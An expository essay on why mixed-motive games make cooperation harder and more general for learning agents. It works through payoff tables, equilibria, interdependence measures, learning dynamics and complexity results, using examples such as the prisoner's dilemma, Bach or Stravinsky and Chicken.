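# Why partly shared interests and several kinds of dependence make cooperation harder, and more general, for learning agents

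## Games, payoffs and learning agents

Multi-agent learning is the area of artificial intelligence research on programs that learn from experience while other agents, human or artificial, act in the same environment. Many of its best-known results came from games such as Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Much other work is on training teams whose members all receive the same reward. Many everyday interactions fit neither pattern. A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale but disagree about the price. Two drivers at a narrow bridge both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather go first.

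Researchers claim that partly shared interests make cooperation harder for learning agents. They also claim that such situations make cooperation a more general problem, because they cover most of the ways agents can affect each other and require more kinds of skill. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) made versions of both claims in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They described two-player games of pure conflict as "especially tractable" and rare, and said that some problems, such as trust and commitment, arise only where motives are mixed.

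A fair test of whether partly shared interests make cooperation harder would compare these games with games of pure conflict and pure common interest that have as many agents, as many actions and as much hidden information. The claim would gain support if some guarantee held at both extremes but failed in between, or if a learning method that does well at the extremes missed, with the same training, an outcome that every agent would prefer. Evidence that teams, whose members have fully shared interests, fail just as often would weaken the claim. They might, since they share several difficulties with agents of mixed motives. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists three: each agent's learning changes the environment of all the others, the number of joint actions grows very quickly as agents join, and unfamiliar partners behave in unfamiliar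 ways. The review also describes a difficulty specific to teams. When a whole team receives a single reward, no member can tell whether its own action or a teammate's earned it, so individual rewards are easier to learn from. However, the review notes that games with individual rewards contain many stable but inferior outcomes.

The field's track record is a poor guide to which games are hard for learning agents, because researchers have not studied all kinds equally. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort multi-agent papers and found that around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Six years later, *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of training environments, still described mixed motives as less systematically covered by benchmarks than pure conflict or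 pure common interest. Go may seem easy partly because researchers have worked on it for decades.

"More general" combines two claims, that partly shared interests are common and that handling them takes additional skills. On the first, Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of all 144 games in which two agents have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest, so pure conflict is rare among them. This doesn't by itself show that mixed motives are common, because the majority includes games of purely common interest and the catalogue lists each game once, however often it occurs in life. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a course page from the Cooperative AI Foundation, goes further and holds that virtually all human interactions could count as mixed. It gives families, sports teams and workplaces as examples, but nobody has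 counted how many interactions fit the description. The claim about skill is easier to test. It gains support if agents need abilities that neither contests nor teams exercise, such as judging whom to trust or settling on one of several fair divisions. It loses support if agents trained only on pure conflict and pure common interest can handle mixed motives without much further learning.

### Payoffs, strategies and equilibria

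A game in the technical sense consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff for each agent under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. In the helping game, two neighbours decide at the same moment whether to help each other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. In this table and those below, one agent chooses the row, the other chooses the column, and the row agent's payoff comes first.

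| Helping game | Help | Don't help |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| Don't help | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

A strategy is a complete plan for choosing an action, and it may involve chance. For example, "help with probability one half" is a strategy. If both neighbours follow it, each gets an average payoff of 1, the mean of the four payoffs.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. We can find one in the helping game by comparing the row agent's two payoffs for each choice the column agent can make. If the column agent helps, the row agent gets 2 for helping and 3 for not helping. If the column agent doesn't help, the row agent gets -1 for helping and 0 for not helping. Not helping is therefore better by 1 in both cases. The same is true for the column agent, so the only equilibrium is for neither agent to help,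 which gives both a payoff of 0.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from 0, 0 to 2, 2 is a Pareto improvement, but neither neighbour can bring it about alone. This makes the helping game a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied social dilemma. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if it allows no Pareto improvement, but it can still leave one agent with a loss. The outcome where only one neighbour helps is Pareto-optimal because any change that repairs the helper's loss makes the other neighbour worse off.

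### Conflict, common interest and the mixture

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling adapted a scene from Sherlock Holmes to distinguish three classes of game. Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they choose the same station and Holmes wins it when they don't, the game is zero-sum. If both win by choosing the same station, whichever it is, they are playing a common-interest game, in which whatever is better for one agent is better for all. If both win by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another, the game is mixed, because they need each other to win but disagree about where to meet.

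Schelling classifies two-agent games by plotting each outcome as a point, with one agent's payoff on each axis. In pure conflict, all the points lie on a line that slopes downward, and in pure common interest, they lie on a line that slopes upward. A game is mixed if at least one pair of points slopes upward and at least one other pair slopes downward. The helping game is mixed because both payoffs rise from (0, 0) to (2, 2), but one rises and the other falls from (2, 2) to (3, -1).

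Schelling named this class of games "mixed-motive". He explained that, for each player, the name refers to "the ambivalence of his relation to the other player", not to confusion about his own wishes. He noted that English has "partner" for common interest and "opponent" for pure conflict, but no very good word for someone who is both.

"General-sum" is a wider term than "mixed-motive". *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines a game as general-sum when its payoffs are unrestricted, so the class includes zero-sum and common-interest games as special cases. In that sense general-sum games are more general by definition, whatever the world is like. Many papers, though, write "general-sum" where they mean "mixed-motive". Formal definitions of mixed motives can also be too broad. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test suite for models that process images and text, counts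 a game as mixed when the rewards are neither identical nor zero-sum. Read literally, this includes a two-member team that always splits its winnings two to one, and a contest over a fixed pile of ten coins. By Schelling's test, the team has a pure common interest, because its members rank all outcomes alike, and the contest is pure conflict.

Games of pure conflict or pure common interest can also easily become mixed. Two agents can rank outcomes in exactly opposite order and still share an interest. If the outcomes are worth (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3), both agents prefer the middle one to a coin toss between the other two, which is worth only 1.5 to each on average. Schelling therefore required the payoffs in pure conflict to lie on a straight line wherever chance can enter. He added that a team member who can threaten to sabotage the work unless paid brings conflict into a common-interest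 game, and that contestants have something to bargain over if one can offer compensation. With a third agent, as Dafoe and colleagues observe, two will usually have something to gain by combining against the other. These cases support the claim about coverage more than the count of 144 does, because they concern what happens when a simple game gains the options that real situations tend to have.

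### Four more games

The helping game has only one equilibrium, and it is a bad one. Other games have different problems, and some have hardly any. In a pure coordination game, the agents only want to match each other's actions.

| Pure coordination | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither agent has any reason to deceive or outdo the other. Their only difficulty is that they can't tell from the payoffs which match to aim for.

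Bach or Stravinsky adds a disagreement between the players, two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. The version below is from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021).

| Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matches are Pareto-optimal equilibria, but one gives the larger total and the other gives equal shares. Two agents with different but reasonable ideas of fairness can therefore fail to match and end up with nothing.

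Chicken describes the two drivers at the bridge.

| Chicken | Yield | Insist |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Insist | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does best when it insists and the other yields, so the advantage goes to whichever agent first convinces the other that it won't back down. If both try this, both suffer heavy losses.

In matching pennies, each agent shows one side of a coin. The row agent wins if the sides match and the column agent wins if they differ.

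| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, -1 | -1, 1 |
| Tails | -1, 1 | 1, -1 |

The game is easy in the sense that an agent can average zero, whatever its opponent does, by showing each side with equal probability. It doesn't need to trust or predict its opponent. But Garrido-Merchán points out that a learning program that can only settle on a fixed action will keep switching in response to its opponent, cycling through the four cells of the payoff table for as long as training lasts.

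Matching pennies is the zero-sum game of the five. Dafoe and colleagues mention that two-player zero-sum games are tractable partly because their solutions are interchangeable. If such a game has several equilibria, each agent can take its strategy from a different one, and the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs. This is not true of pure coordination, where both agents get zero if one plays "Left" from the first equilibrium and the other plays "Right" from the second. Some of the difficulty of learning to cooperate therefore exists even without a conflict of interest, and a fair test of whether partly shared interests make cooperation harder has to subtract it.

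### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that have earned more. It learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the program can observe. Game theorists call this a strategy. In the helping game, a learner whose neighbour always helps earns 2 when it helps and 3 when it doesn't. If the neighbour never helps, the learner earns -1 when it helps and 0 when it doesn't. In both cases it learns to stop helping.

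The better choice can change if the two agents meet again. In a repeated game, they play the same payoff table round after round and may remember what happened. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A reward one round away is multiplied by γ, a reward two rounds away by γ², and so on. Suppose the neighbour helps until the agent first refuses, then never helps again. Always helping is worth 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ), while refusing is worth 3 immediately and nothing later. Helping is at least as good as refusing when γ is at least 1/3. At γ = 0.9, helping is worth 20 and refusing 3. At γ = 0.2, helping is worth 2.5 and refusing is still worth 3.

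This calculation matters for interpreting experiments. Garrido-Merchán does it for a prisoner's dilemma with other payoffs, gets a threshold of 1/2, and remarks that an experiment which finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured only the threshold, not anything about the learning algorithm. Memory matters too, because a policy that can't condition on the past can't respond to a refusal to cooperate. Two studies of the same game can reach opposite conclusions about whether agents learn to cooperate merely because γ or the agents' memory differs.

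In most simulations, the agents' situation also changes. A Markov game represents this with a state that all the agents share. Their joint actions determine both the payoffs in the current state and the chances of moving to each possible next state. A repeated game is the special case in which the state never changes. Suppose the neighbours reach each other by a common road. While it is open, they play the helping game as above. If neither helps in a round, the road becomes blocked, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 2 instead of 1 until both have helped once. Refusing together therefore makes later help less rewarding for the helper, even if neither neighbour remembers the refusal. A policy can also specify different actions for an open road and a blocked one.

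The simplest way for an agent to learn in a Markov game is to improve its own reward while treating the other agents as part of a fixed environment. Such an agent is called an independent learner, or in some papers a naive learner. Its assumption holds only while the other agents' policies stay fixed, so it fails when they learn too, which causes many convergence problems.

A high score in self-play is weak evidence that an agent can cooperate with strangers, because self-play tests the agent with the partners it trained with. Cross-play tests it with partners from separate training runs. In a pure coordination game, one run may settle on "Left" and another on "Right". Agents from the same run then score a perfect 1 together, but an agent from one run scores 0 with an agent from the other.

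Stastny and colleagues ran this comparison on small two-agent games, using learning methods designed to produce cooperation and agents that knew each other's rewards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents typically still cooperated in cross-play. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, with the payoffs above, separate training runs settled on different matches. When agents from separate runs were paired, their scores fell slightly if they had trained towards the same standard of fairness and steeply if their standards differed. Neither agent can gain from a mismatch in that game, so the loss can't be explained by the selfishness that undermines cooperation in the helping game.

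## The ways one agent's outcome can depend on another

Cooperation goes wrong for different reasons in the helping game and in Bach or Stravinsky, and social psychology has a method for measuring the difference. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set it out in *Interpersonal Relations* (1978), which completed their interdependence theory. Agents are interdependent when one agent's outcome depends on what another does. Kelley and Thibaut wrote about people, but their method needs only a payoff table, so it also works for programs.

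### Own, partner and joint control

The method uses the arithmetic of analysis of variance, a statistical technique that divides the differences among a set of numbers by their causes. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) explains the steps for a table with two actions per agent. Here are the row agent's payoffs in the helping game, with the averages added.

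| Row agent's payoff | Neighbour helps | Neighbour doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 2 | -1 | 0.5 |
| Don't help | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | -0.5 | |

Own control is the part of the agent's payoff that depends on its own action. It is the difference between the row averages, 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which is negative because the agent does better on average by not helping. Partner control is the part that depends on the other agent's action. It is the difference between the column averages, 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3. Joint control is the part that depends on how the two actions combine, and it is the difference between the diagonal averages. The row agent averages 1 when the neighbours do the same thing (2 or 0) and also when they do different things (−1 or 3), so joint control is zero.

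Kelley and Thibaut called the three parts reflexive control, fate control and behaviour control. In *An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations* (2003), Kelley and five colleagues called them actor, partner and joint control, and stated that combinations of the three produce every possible two-by-two pattern. This works because each of the four payoffs equals the overall average plus or minus half of each part. For example, when both neighbours help, the row agent gets 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 2.

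The table below gives the row agent's three parts in all five games. A positive number means the row agent does better with the first action listed for that game in the previous section (helping, Left, Bach, yielding, Heads) or, for joint control, when it matches the other agent.

| Game | Own | Partner | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping game | -1 | 3 | 0 |
| Pure coordination | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 1 | 1 | 3 |
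| Chicken | 0 | 2 | -1 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Pure coordination and matching pennies look alike here because in both games the row agent wants only to match. The column agent's joint control is 1 in pure coordination and −2 in matching pennies, so we can't tell from one agent's three numbers whether the other is a partner or an opponent.

### Temptation, goodwill and coordination

The three parts affect a learner differently. Suppose the column agent takes the first action with probability q. The row agent's average gain from choosing its own first action instead of its second is then

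own control + (2q − 1) × joint control.

Partner control doesn't appear in the formula. It may be the largest part of an agent's payoff, as it is in the helping game, but an independent learner has no reason to respond to it because the learner's own actions in the current round can't change it.

Own control creates temptation when the action that is better for one agent hurts the other. In the helping game, the formula gives −1 for every q, so a learner learns not to help even if it completely misjudges its neighbour.

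Partner control makes each agent rely on the other's goodwill. *Archetypal games generate diverse models* gives two examples of pure partner control. One is the COVID-19 slogan "My mask protects you, your mask protects me." The other is a Buddhist story of two people chained in place, each with a spoon too long to feed themselves but long enough to feed the other. A learning agent in the story would get the same average reward whether or not it fed its companion, so its reward would give it no reason to do either. If lifting the spoon reduced its reward even slightly, it would learn to stop, however hungry its companion was.

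Joint control creates the problem of coordination, because the better action now depends on q. In pure coordination, the gain from going left is 2q − 1, which is positive whenever the other agent is more likely than not to go left. Bach or Stravinsky adds own control, which favours Bach for the row agent and Stravinsky for the column agent. The row agent's gain from choosing Bach is 1 + 3(2q − 1), so it should choose Bach whenever q is above 1/3. For the column agent, own control favours Stravinsky by 0.5 and joint control is 1.5, so it should choose Bach only if the row agent does so with a probability above 2/3. If each thinks the other equally likely to choose either concert, the row agent goes to Bach, the column agent goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. Two independent learners that start by choosing each concert with equal probability are likewise pushed towards different concerts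 at first, whereas learners in pure coordination that start with equal probabilities are not pushed apart. In this small example, opposed interests add to a difficulty that common-interest games already have.

### Alignment, power, numbers and shared states

Kelley and Thibaut also wanted a measure of how far two agents' interests agree. They compared what an agent's action does to itself with what the same action does to the other, and they compared the two agents' joint control. If we write O, P and J for own, partner and joint control, with a subscript for each agent, their index of correspondence is

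2(O₁P₂ + P₁O₂ + J₁J₂) / (O₁² + P₁² + J₁² + O₂² + P₂² + J₂²).

The score runs from −1 in matching pennies, which is pure conflict, to +1 in pure coordination. Chicken scores 0.2 and Bach or Stravinsky about 0.5. The helping game scores −0.6, closer to pure conflict than either of those games, although both neighbours would gain by helping each other.

A score of zero is ambiguous, because it applies both to two agents that have no effect on each other and to the two people with long spoons, who depend on each other entirely. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, therefore use a separate index of dependence, which divides P² + J² by O² + P² + J². On this index, agents with no effect on each other score 0, the people with spoons score 1, and each neighbour in the helping game scores 0.9.

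Victor and Blackburn disputed the assumption in organisation theory that conflict between departments grows with their interdependence. In their example, a sales manager and a credit manager must each approve or reject an order. Own control is 6 for each manager and partner control is 3, so each has a dependence of 0.2. If the customer is reliable, both managers want two approvals. If the customer's credit is doubtful, the sales manager wants two approvals and the credit manager wants two rejections. By Kelley and Thibaut's formula, correspondence is 0.8 in the first case and −0.8 in the second, while dependence is 0.2 in both. More dependence therefore doesn't by itself make cooperation harder, because it also matters whether the action that suits one agent suits the other.

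Dependence can also be unequal. *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life* (Columbus, Molho and colleagues, 2020) describes a couple in which one partner doesn't care whether the other helps with the cleaning, while the other is hurt when the first doesn't help. The indifferent partner has more power. In a helping game with such payoffs, repetition would no longer sustain cooperation, because the agent that needs help couldn't reward or punish the other by giving or refusing its own help. It would need some other means of influence, such as a threat to do harm.

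With three agents and two actions each, one agent's payoff has seven parts. One depends on its own action, two on the other agents' separate actions (partner control), three on how a pair of actions combine, and one on all three actions together. One of the pairs consists of the other two agents' actions, so an agent can gain or lose from how well the others coordinate without being able to take part. With ten such agents, the number of parts rises to 1,023. These changes give reason to doubt Victor and Blackburn's assumption that most of the basic processes stay the same as more parties join.

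McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) point out in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* that agents in Markov games affect each other's payoffs both directly and indirectly, by changing the environment they share. When the neighbours let the road become blocked, own control in the next round changes from −1 to −2 while partner control stays at 3. The payoff table for the round in which they refused doesn't show this change. Columbus and Molho (2021) argue in *Subjective Interdependence and Prosocial Behaviour* that influence over another person's options matters only insofar as it changes that person's outcomes. That is right for anyone who can calculate all the consequences in advance, but a learner has to discover them from later rewards, which also depend on what the other agents have done to the road in the meantime.

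### Given and effective payoffs

An agent may care about more than its own payoff. Kelley and Thibaut distinguished the given matrix, which contains the payoffs that the circumstances and the agent's own needs provide, from the effective matrix, which contains the payoffs as the agent weighs them when it acts. An agent can turn the given matrix into the effective one by caring about the other agent's payoff, the sum of both payoffs, the gap between them, or its own lead. The next table shows how each attitude changes the row agent's three parts in the helping game.

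| What the row agent tries to maximise | Own | Partner | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff (the given matrix) | -1 | 3 | 0 |
| The neighbour's payoff | 3 | -1 | 0 |
| The sum of both payoffs | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Its lead over the neighbour | -4 | 4 | 0 |
| Equality (the smallest gap) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

An agent that cares about its neighbour has a reason of its own to help, because its action affects the neighbour's payoff. If it gives the neighbour's payoff a weight w and its own a weight of 1, its own control becomes −1 + 3w, so it helps when w is above 1/3. In the repeated game of the previous section, the discount factor γ also had to reach 1/3. The thresholds match because in both cases the agent gives up 1 for a gain of 3, which it weights by w when the gain goes to the neighbour and by γ when the gain comes later.

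An agent that wants only to minimise the gap between its own outcome and its neighbour's is no longer tempted to accept help without giving it. But it now faces a pure coordination game, in which neither neighbour helping is just as good to it as both helping.

Kelley and Thibaut also described changes that don't alter the agents' motives. One agent can commit to an action first, so that the other only has to respond, or the two can take turns. If the friends in Bach or Stravinsky alternate between concerts, their payoffs average 3 and 1.5 per evening.

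Borden illustrates a change of motive with a couple and an untidy flat. The man's ratings resemble the helping game. His own control is 5 against cleaning, his partner control is 9 in favour of her cleaning, and he has no joint control. The woman, however, would rather clean than leave the flat dirty, and the index of correspondence is 0.16. Once each takes the other's feelings into account, his own control shrinks to 2 against cleaning and he gains joint control of 4 from doing things together. He now prefers to clean if she does, and correspondence rises to 0.61. Borden asked whether people really go through such a step or whether it is only a convenient description. Kelley held that the process is real, but this is hard to check because a person's actions reflect only the effective matrix.

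With programs, the designer writes the step into the reward, so nobody has to infer it. McKee and colleagues did this by giving each agent a target for how reward should be divided between it and the rest of its group. The target is an angle, where 0° means all the reward goes to the agent, 45° means equal shares and 90° means all of it goes to the others. The agent learns from its ordinary reward minus a penalty for missing the target. They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In Cleanup, a simulated game in which someone has to do unrewarded work before anyone can collect rewards, populations with a target of 0° ended with an average group reward of about −10, those with 45° about 1, and those with 90° 564. The best result, 1,939, came from mixed populations whose average target was 75°.

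These numbers support the idea that changing agents' motives can get a group out of a social dilemma, with two caveats. McKee and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by testing it on altruistic populations, which may have favoured those populations. A small proportion of the agents in them also collected most of the reward. The poor result for equal shares may be related to the odd effect of equality in the helping game, since the angle stays the same when everyone's reward shrinks in proportion, and agents can then meet the target while earning almost nothing.

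### How general partly shared interests are

Dafoe and colleagues use a catalogue of 144 two-by-two games as evidence that pure conflict is rare. Six of the games are pure common interest, six are pure conflict, and the other 132, or 92%, are mixed. Each agent can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 pairs of rankings. In 24 of these pairs the agents' rankings are identical, and in another 24 they are reversed. Swapping the two rows or the two columns doesn't change the game, so each game accounts for four pairs. When each agent has three actions, there are nine outcomes, and if every ranking were equally likely, only one game in 362,880 would be pure conflict.

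Many of the 132 mixed games are easy, though. In 30 of them, both agents rank the same outcome first. The prisoner's dilemma is the only game in the catalogue where each agent has an action that is best whatever the other does, but those actions lead to an outcome that both like less than another. The catalogue excludes games with ties, so it doesn't include pure coordination, Bach or Stravinsky, or matching pennies. The count supports the claim that mixed games are the general case, but it doesn't measure how hard they are.

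Dafoe and colleagues argue that in groups larger than two, agents can't all be pure opponents of one another. Suppose A and B are pure opponents, so that one gains whenever the other loses, and B and C are too. Then a change that hurts B helps both A and C, which gives A and C a shared interest. They allow one exception, a set of separate two-player contests in which no agent can interfere with the others' contests. Otherwise, when three agents' actions affect one another, at least two of them must share some interest, though it may only be an interest in combining against the third.

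Neither argument is about how often each kind of situation occurs. Columbus and colleagues asked people to report on their actual interactions over one week. In one study, 139 couples reported 6,766 situations with each other. In another, 284 people reported 7,248 situations with anyone they met. In both, participants saw most of their interactions as involving moderate mutual dependence, equal power and corresponding interests. They reported less cooperation where they saw more conflict of interests.

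This is evidence against the idea that everyday life is mostly a series of prisoner's dilemmas. It doesn't refute the claim that most interactions are mixed, because interests can largely correspond and still differ in part. The given matrix also can't be inferred from these reports. Someone who loves their partner may see little conflict because they already count the partner's wishes as their own. Columbus and Molho add that courts, police and gossip make selfish behaviour less rewarding, so people may experience corresponding interests partly because institutions have already removed some of the conflict. Artificial agents that meet as strangers, without such institutions, might face more conflict. The studies also leave out joint control, because earlier research suggested that people can't tell situations apart by how much coordination they need. The studies therefore can't show how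 common coordination problems are.

Machine learning's early preference for pure conflict matched neither the catalogue nor daily life. In the citation analysis by Dafoe and colleagues, only 4% of the multi-agent citations in other multi-agent research went to work on pure conflict, a share much lower than machine learning's and closer to that of economics. The analysis describes the field as of 2020, and Dafoe and colleagues call their keywords a rough proxy. Even then, most of machine learning's multi-agent citations went to other kinds of work. Some of the research on conflict also proved useful elsewhere. Poker researchers developed counterfactual regret minimisation, which adjusts a strategy according to how much better the alternatives would have done, and others later used it to improve results in mixed-motive games. That counts a little against the claim that such games need entirely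 different skills.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) connects agents' incentives to the ways groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goals fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate, but their cooperation is the problem.

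Pure coordination, which involves only joint control, is the clearest case of miscoordination. The helping game and Chicken can end in conflict. So can Bach or Stravinsky. If two friends end up at different concerts, their failure counts as conflict because they wanted different concerts, even though it looks like miscoordination. Telling the friends each other's plans would be enough if they only wanted to match, but since their preferences differ, they may still disagree about who should give way.

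Collusion can have the same payoff table as cooperation. Suppose the two neighbours are shops, and "helping" means keeping prices high. Each shop gives up 1 by not undercutting its rival, and the rival gains 3. Both shops earn more if both keep their prices high, just as both neighbours do better if both help. But customers pay the higher prices, and the table doesn't include their losses.

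## What theory proves about learning when interests partly conflict

A payoff table lists the outcomes that agents could reach, but which one they reach also depends on how they learn. Mathematicians have proved strong guarantees for two-player games of pure conflict and for games of pure common interest, but most of these guarantees fail when interests are only partly shared. The theorems concern three separate questions: how long it takes to calculate an equilibrium, whether learning agents ever settle at one, and how good it is. In the helping game, the equilibrium is easy to calculate and learning agents settle at it easily, but it is a bad outcome.

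### What opponents and teams can count on

Suppose the row agent in matching pennies wins 2 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and the column agent loses 2. If the row agent shows heads with probability x, it averages 3x − 1 against heads and 1 − 2x against tails. The lower of these two averages is highest at x = 0.4, where both equal 0.2, so the row agent can guarantee itself an average of 0.2 whatever the column agent does. By the same calculation, the column agent can hold the row agent to 0.2 by showing heads with probability 0.4.

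John von Neumann proved in the 1920s that these two numbers match in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies that give each agent its best guarantee, so they are interchangeable and all worth the same. Finding an equilibrium is a linear program, which here maximises v subject to 3x − 1 ≥ v and 1 − 2x ≥ v, with one condition for each action of the opponent. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*).

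When all agents receive the same payoff, anyone who knows the payoff table can find an equilibrium by picking the outcome with the highest payoff, since no agent can gain by deviating from it. Learning agents that each raise their own average payoff in small steps also raise everyone else's, but they may stop at an equilibrium with a lower payoff. Suppose matching on Left pays 3, matching on Right pays 1, and mismatching pays 0. An agent then gains 4q − 1 by choosing Left instead of Right, where q is the probability that its partner chooses Left. Two learners that both start with a probability below 1/4 of choosing Left will settle on Right.

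When interests partly conflict, the payoff an agent can guarantee itself may be very low. In the helping game, the best guarantee is 0, which an agent gets by never helping, while mutual help gives each agent 2. In Bach or Stravinsky, the row agent can guarantee itself an average of 4/3 by choosing Bach with probability 1/3, and the column agent can guarantee itself 2/3 by choosing Bach with probability 2/3. If both play safe, they go to different concerts five evenings out of nine on average, and each does worse than if they always went to the same concert, whichever it was. Equilibria can also differ in value, as *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) points out for general-sum games. The three equilibria in Bach or Stravinsky give the row and column agents 4 and 1, 2 and 2, or 4/3 and 2/3, so an agent that aims for an equilibrium must also choose which one.

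### The gradient in the helping game

The shared hill fails in a different way. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two neighbours help. Agent 1's average payoff is the sum of its four possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

u₁ = 2p₁p₂ − p₁(1 − p₂) + 3(1 − p₁)p₂ + 0 = 3p₂ − p₁.

A learner that follows its gradient changes its own policy in whichever direction raises its payoff. Agent 1's gradient, the rate at which u₁ changes with p₁, is −1 whatever the two agents' policies are. Agent 1's payoff depends three times as strongly on p₂, but only agent 2 can change p₂, and agent 2's gradient is also −1.

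Suppose both agents start at 1/2 and lower their probability of helping by 0.1 at each step. At every step, agent 1 gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.3 from its neighbour's. Its payoff falls from 1 to 0.8 after the first step, and to 0 after the fifth, when neither agent helps. Both learners have been increasing the same function, −(p₁ + p₂), which is highest where their total payoff, 2(p₁ + p₂), is lowest.

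If each neighbour instead received half the total reward, which is p₁ + p₂, both gradients would be +1 and the same learners would learn to help. The two versions have the same agents, actions, information and learning method, so only the rewards can explain the difference. This is strong evidence that mixed motives can make cooperation harder, but it comes from the prisoner's dilemma, and no other game in the catalogue of 144 has its unusually bad structure.

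The derivation also assumes that the neighbours meet only once or can't remember what happened. If they meet repeatedly, remember past meetings and are patient enough, full cooperation becomes one of many equilibria, a result known as the folk theorem. Opponent-shaping methods such as LOLA instead let a learner account for how its behaviour changes what the other learns, which gives it some influence over the missing 3.

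### Learning against a moving target

Agent 1's payoff would have risen by 0.1 per step if its neighbour had stayed at 1/2. It fell because the neighbour was learning too. Each learner's environment changes as the others learn, a problem researchers call non-stationarity.

In the helping game, non-stationarity changes the rewards but not which action is better. With joint control it can change both, as matching pennies shows. If x and y are the agents' probabilities of heads minus 1/2, the row agent's payoff is 4xy and the column agent's is −4xy, so their gradients are 4y and −4x. Two learners that follow these gradients in very small steps circle the equilibrium forever at the same distance, and over a full circle each agent's average probability of heads is 1/2, the equilibrium value. With steps of 0.05 times the gradient, the distance grows by 2% per step until one agent's probability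 reaches 0 or 1. The guarantee for zero-sum games therefore doesn't extend to the current behaviour of every learning method.

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) gives a general way to separate climbing from circling. It uses a matrix J that records how much each agent's gradient changes when any agent's policy changes. J is the sum of a symmetric part, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and the agents' gradients all climb one common function. If S is zero everywhere, the game is a Hamiltonian game, and following the gradients can make the agents' policies go in circles.

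With two agents and two actions each, the diagonal of J is zero and the other two entries are twice the agents' joint control. The table gives these entries for the running examples.

| Game | Row agent's entry | Column agent's entry | Symmetric part | Antisymmetric part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chicken | -2 | -2 | -2 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
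| Matching pennies | 4 | -4 | 0 | 4 |
| Helping game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A follow-up, *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019), repeats the original paper's judgement that potential games and Hamiltonian games are both easy to solve, which leaves mixtures of the two as the hard cases. This doesn't establish that games between fully shared and fully opposed interests are harder, because the two parts of J don't correspond to shared and opposed interests. The helping game has no joint control, so it is both a potential game and a Hamiltonian game by these definitions, yet the neighbours' gradients take them straight to mutual refusal. In Bach or Stravinsky, doubling all the column agent's payoffs removes the circling part, although it changes none of that agent's preferences. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) adds that splitting the matrix doesn't split the game, since in general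 no potential game and Hamiltonian game add up to the original. The method helps to explain why learners fail to settle, but it can't identify a social dilemma.

### The cost of calculating an equilibrium

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if agents may choose their actions at random. His proof doesn't provide an efficient way to find one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding an equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, which means that an efficient method for it would also yield efficient methods for every other problem in the class. Their proof covered games with three or more players, and others soon extended it to two.

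The typical PPAD problem is a search through a network of points joined by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out. The searcher knows a point where a path begins. The path must end somewhere, so a solution exists, but the network may have exponentially many points, and the known methods may have to visit a large share of them. Nobody has proved that there is no fast method for PPAD problems. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou believe there is none because decades of attempts have failed to find one. They are a little less confident of this than they are about the better-known NP-complete problems, which include finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

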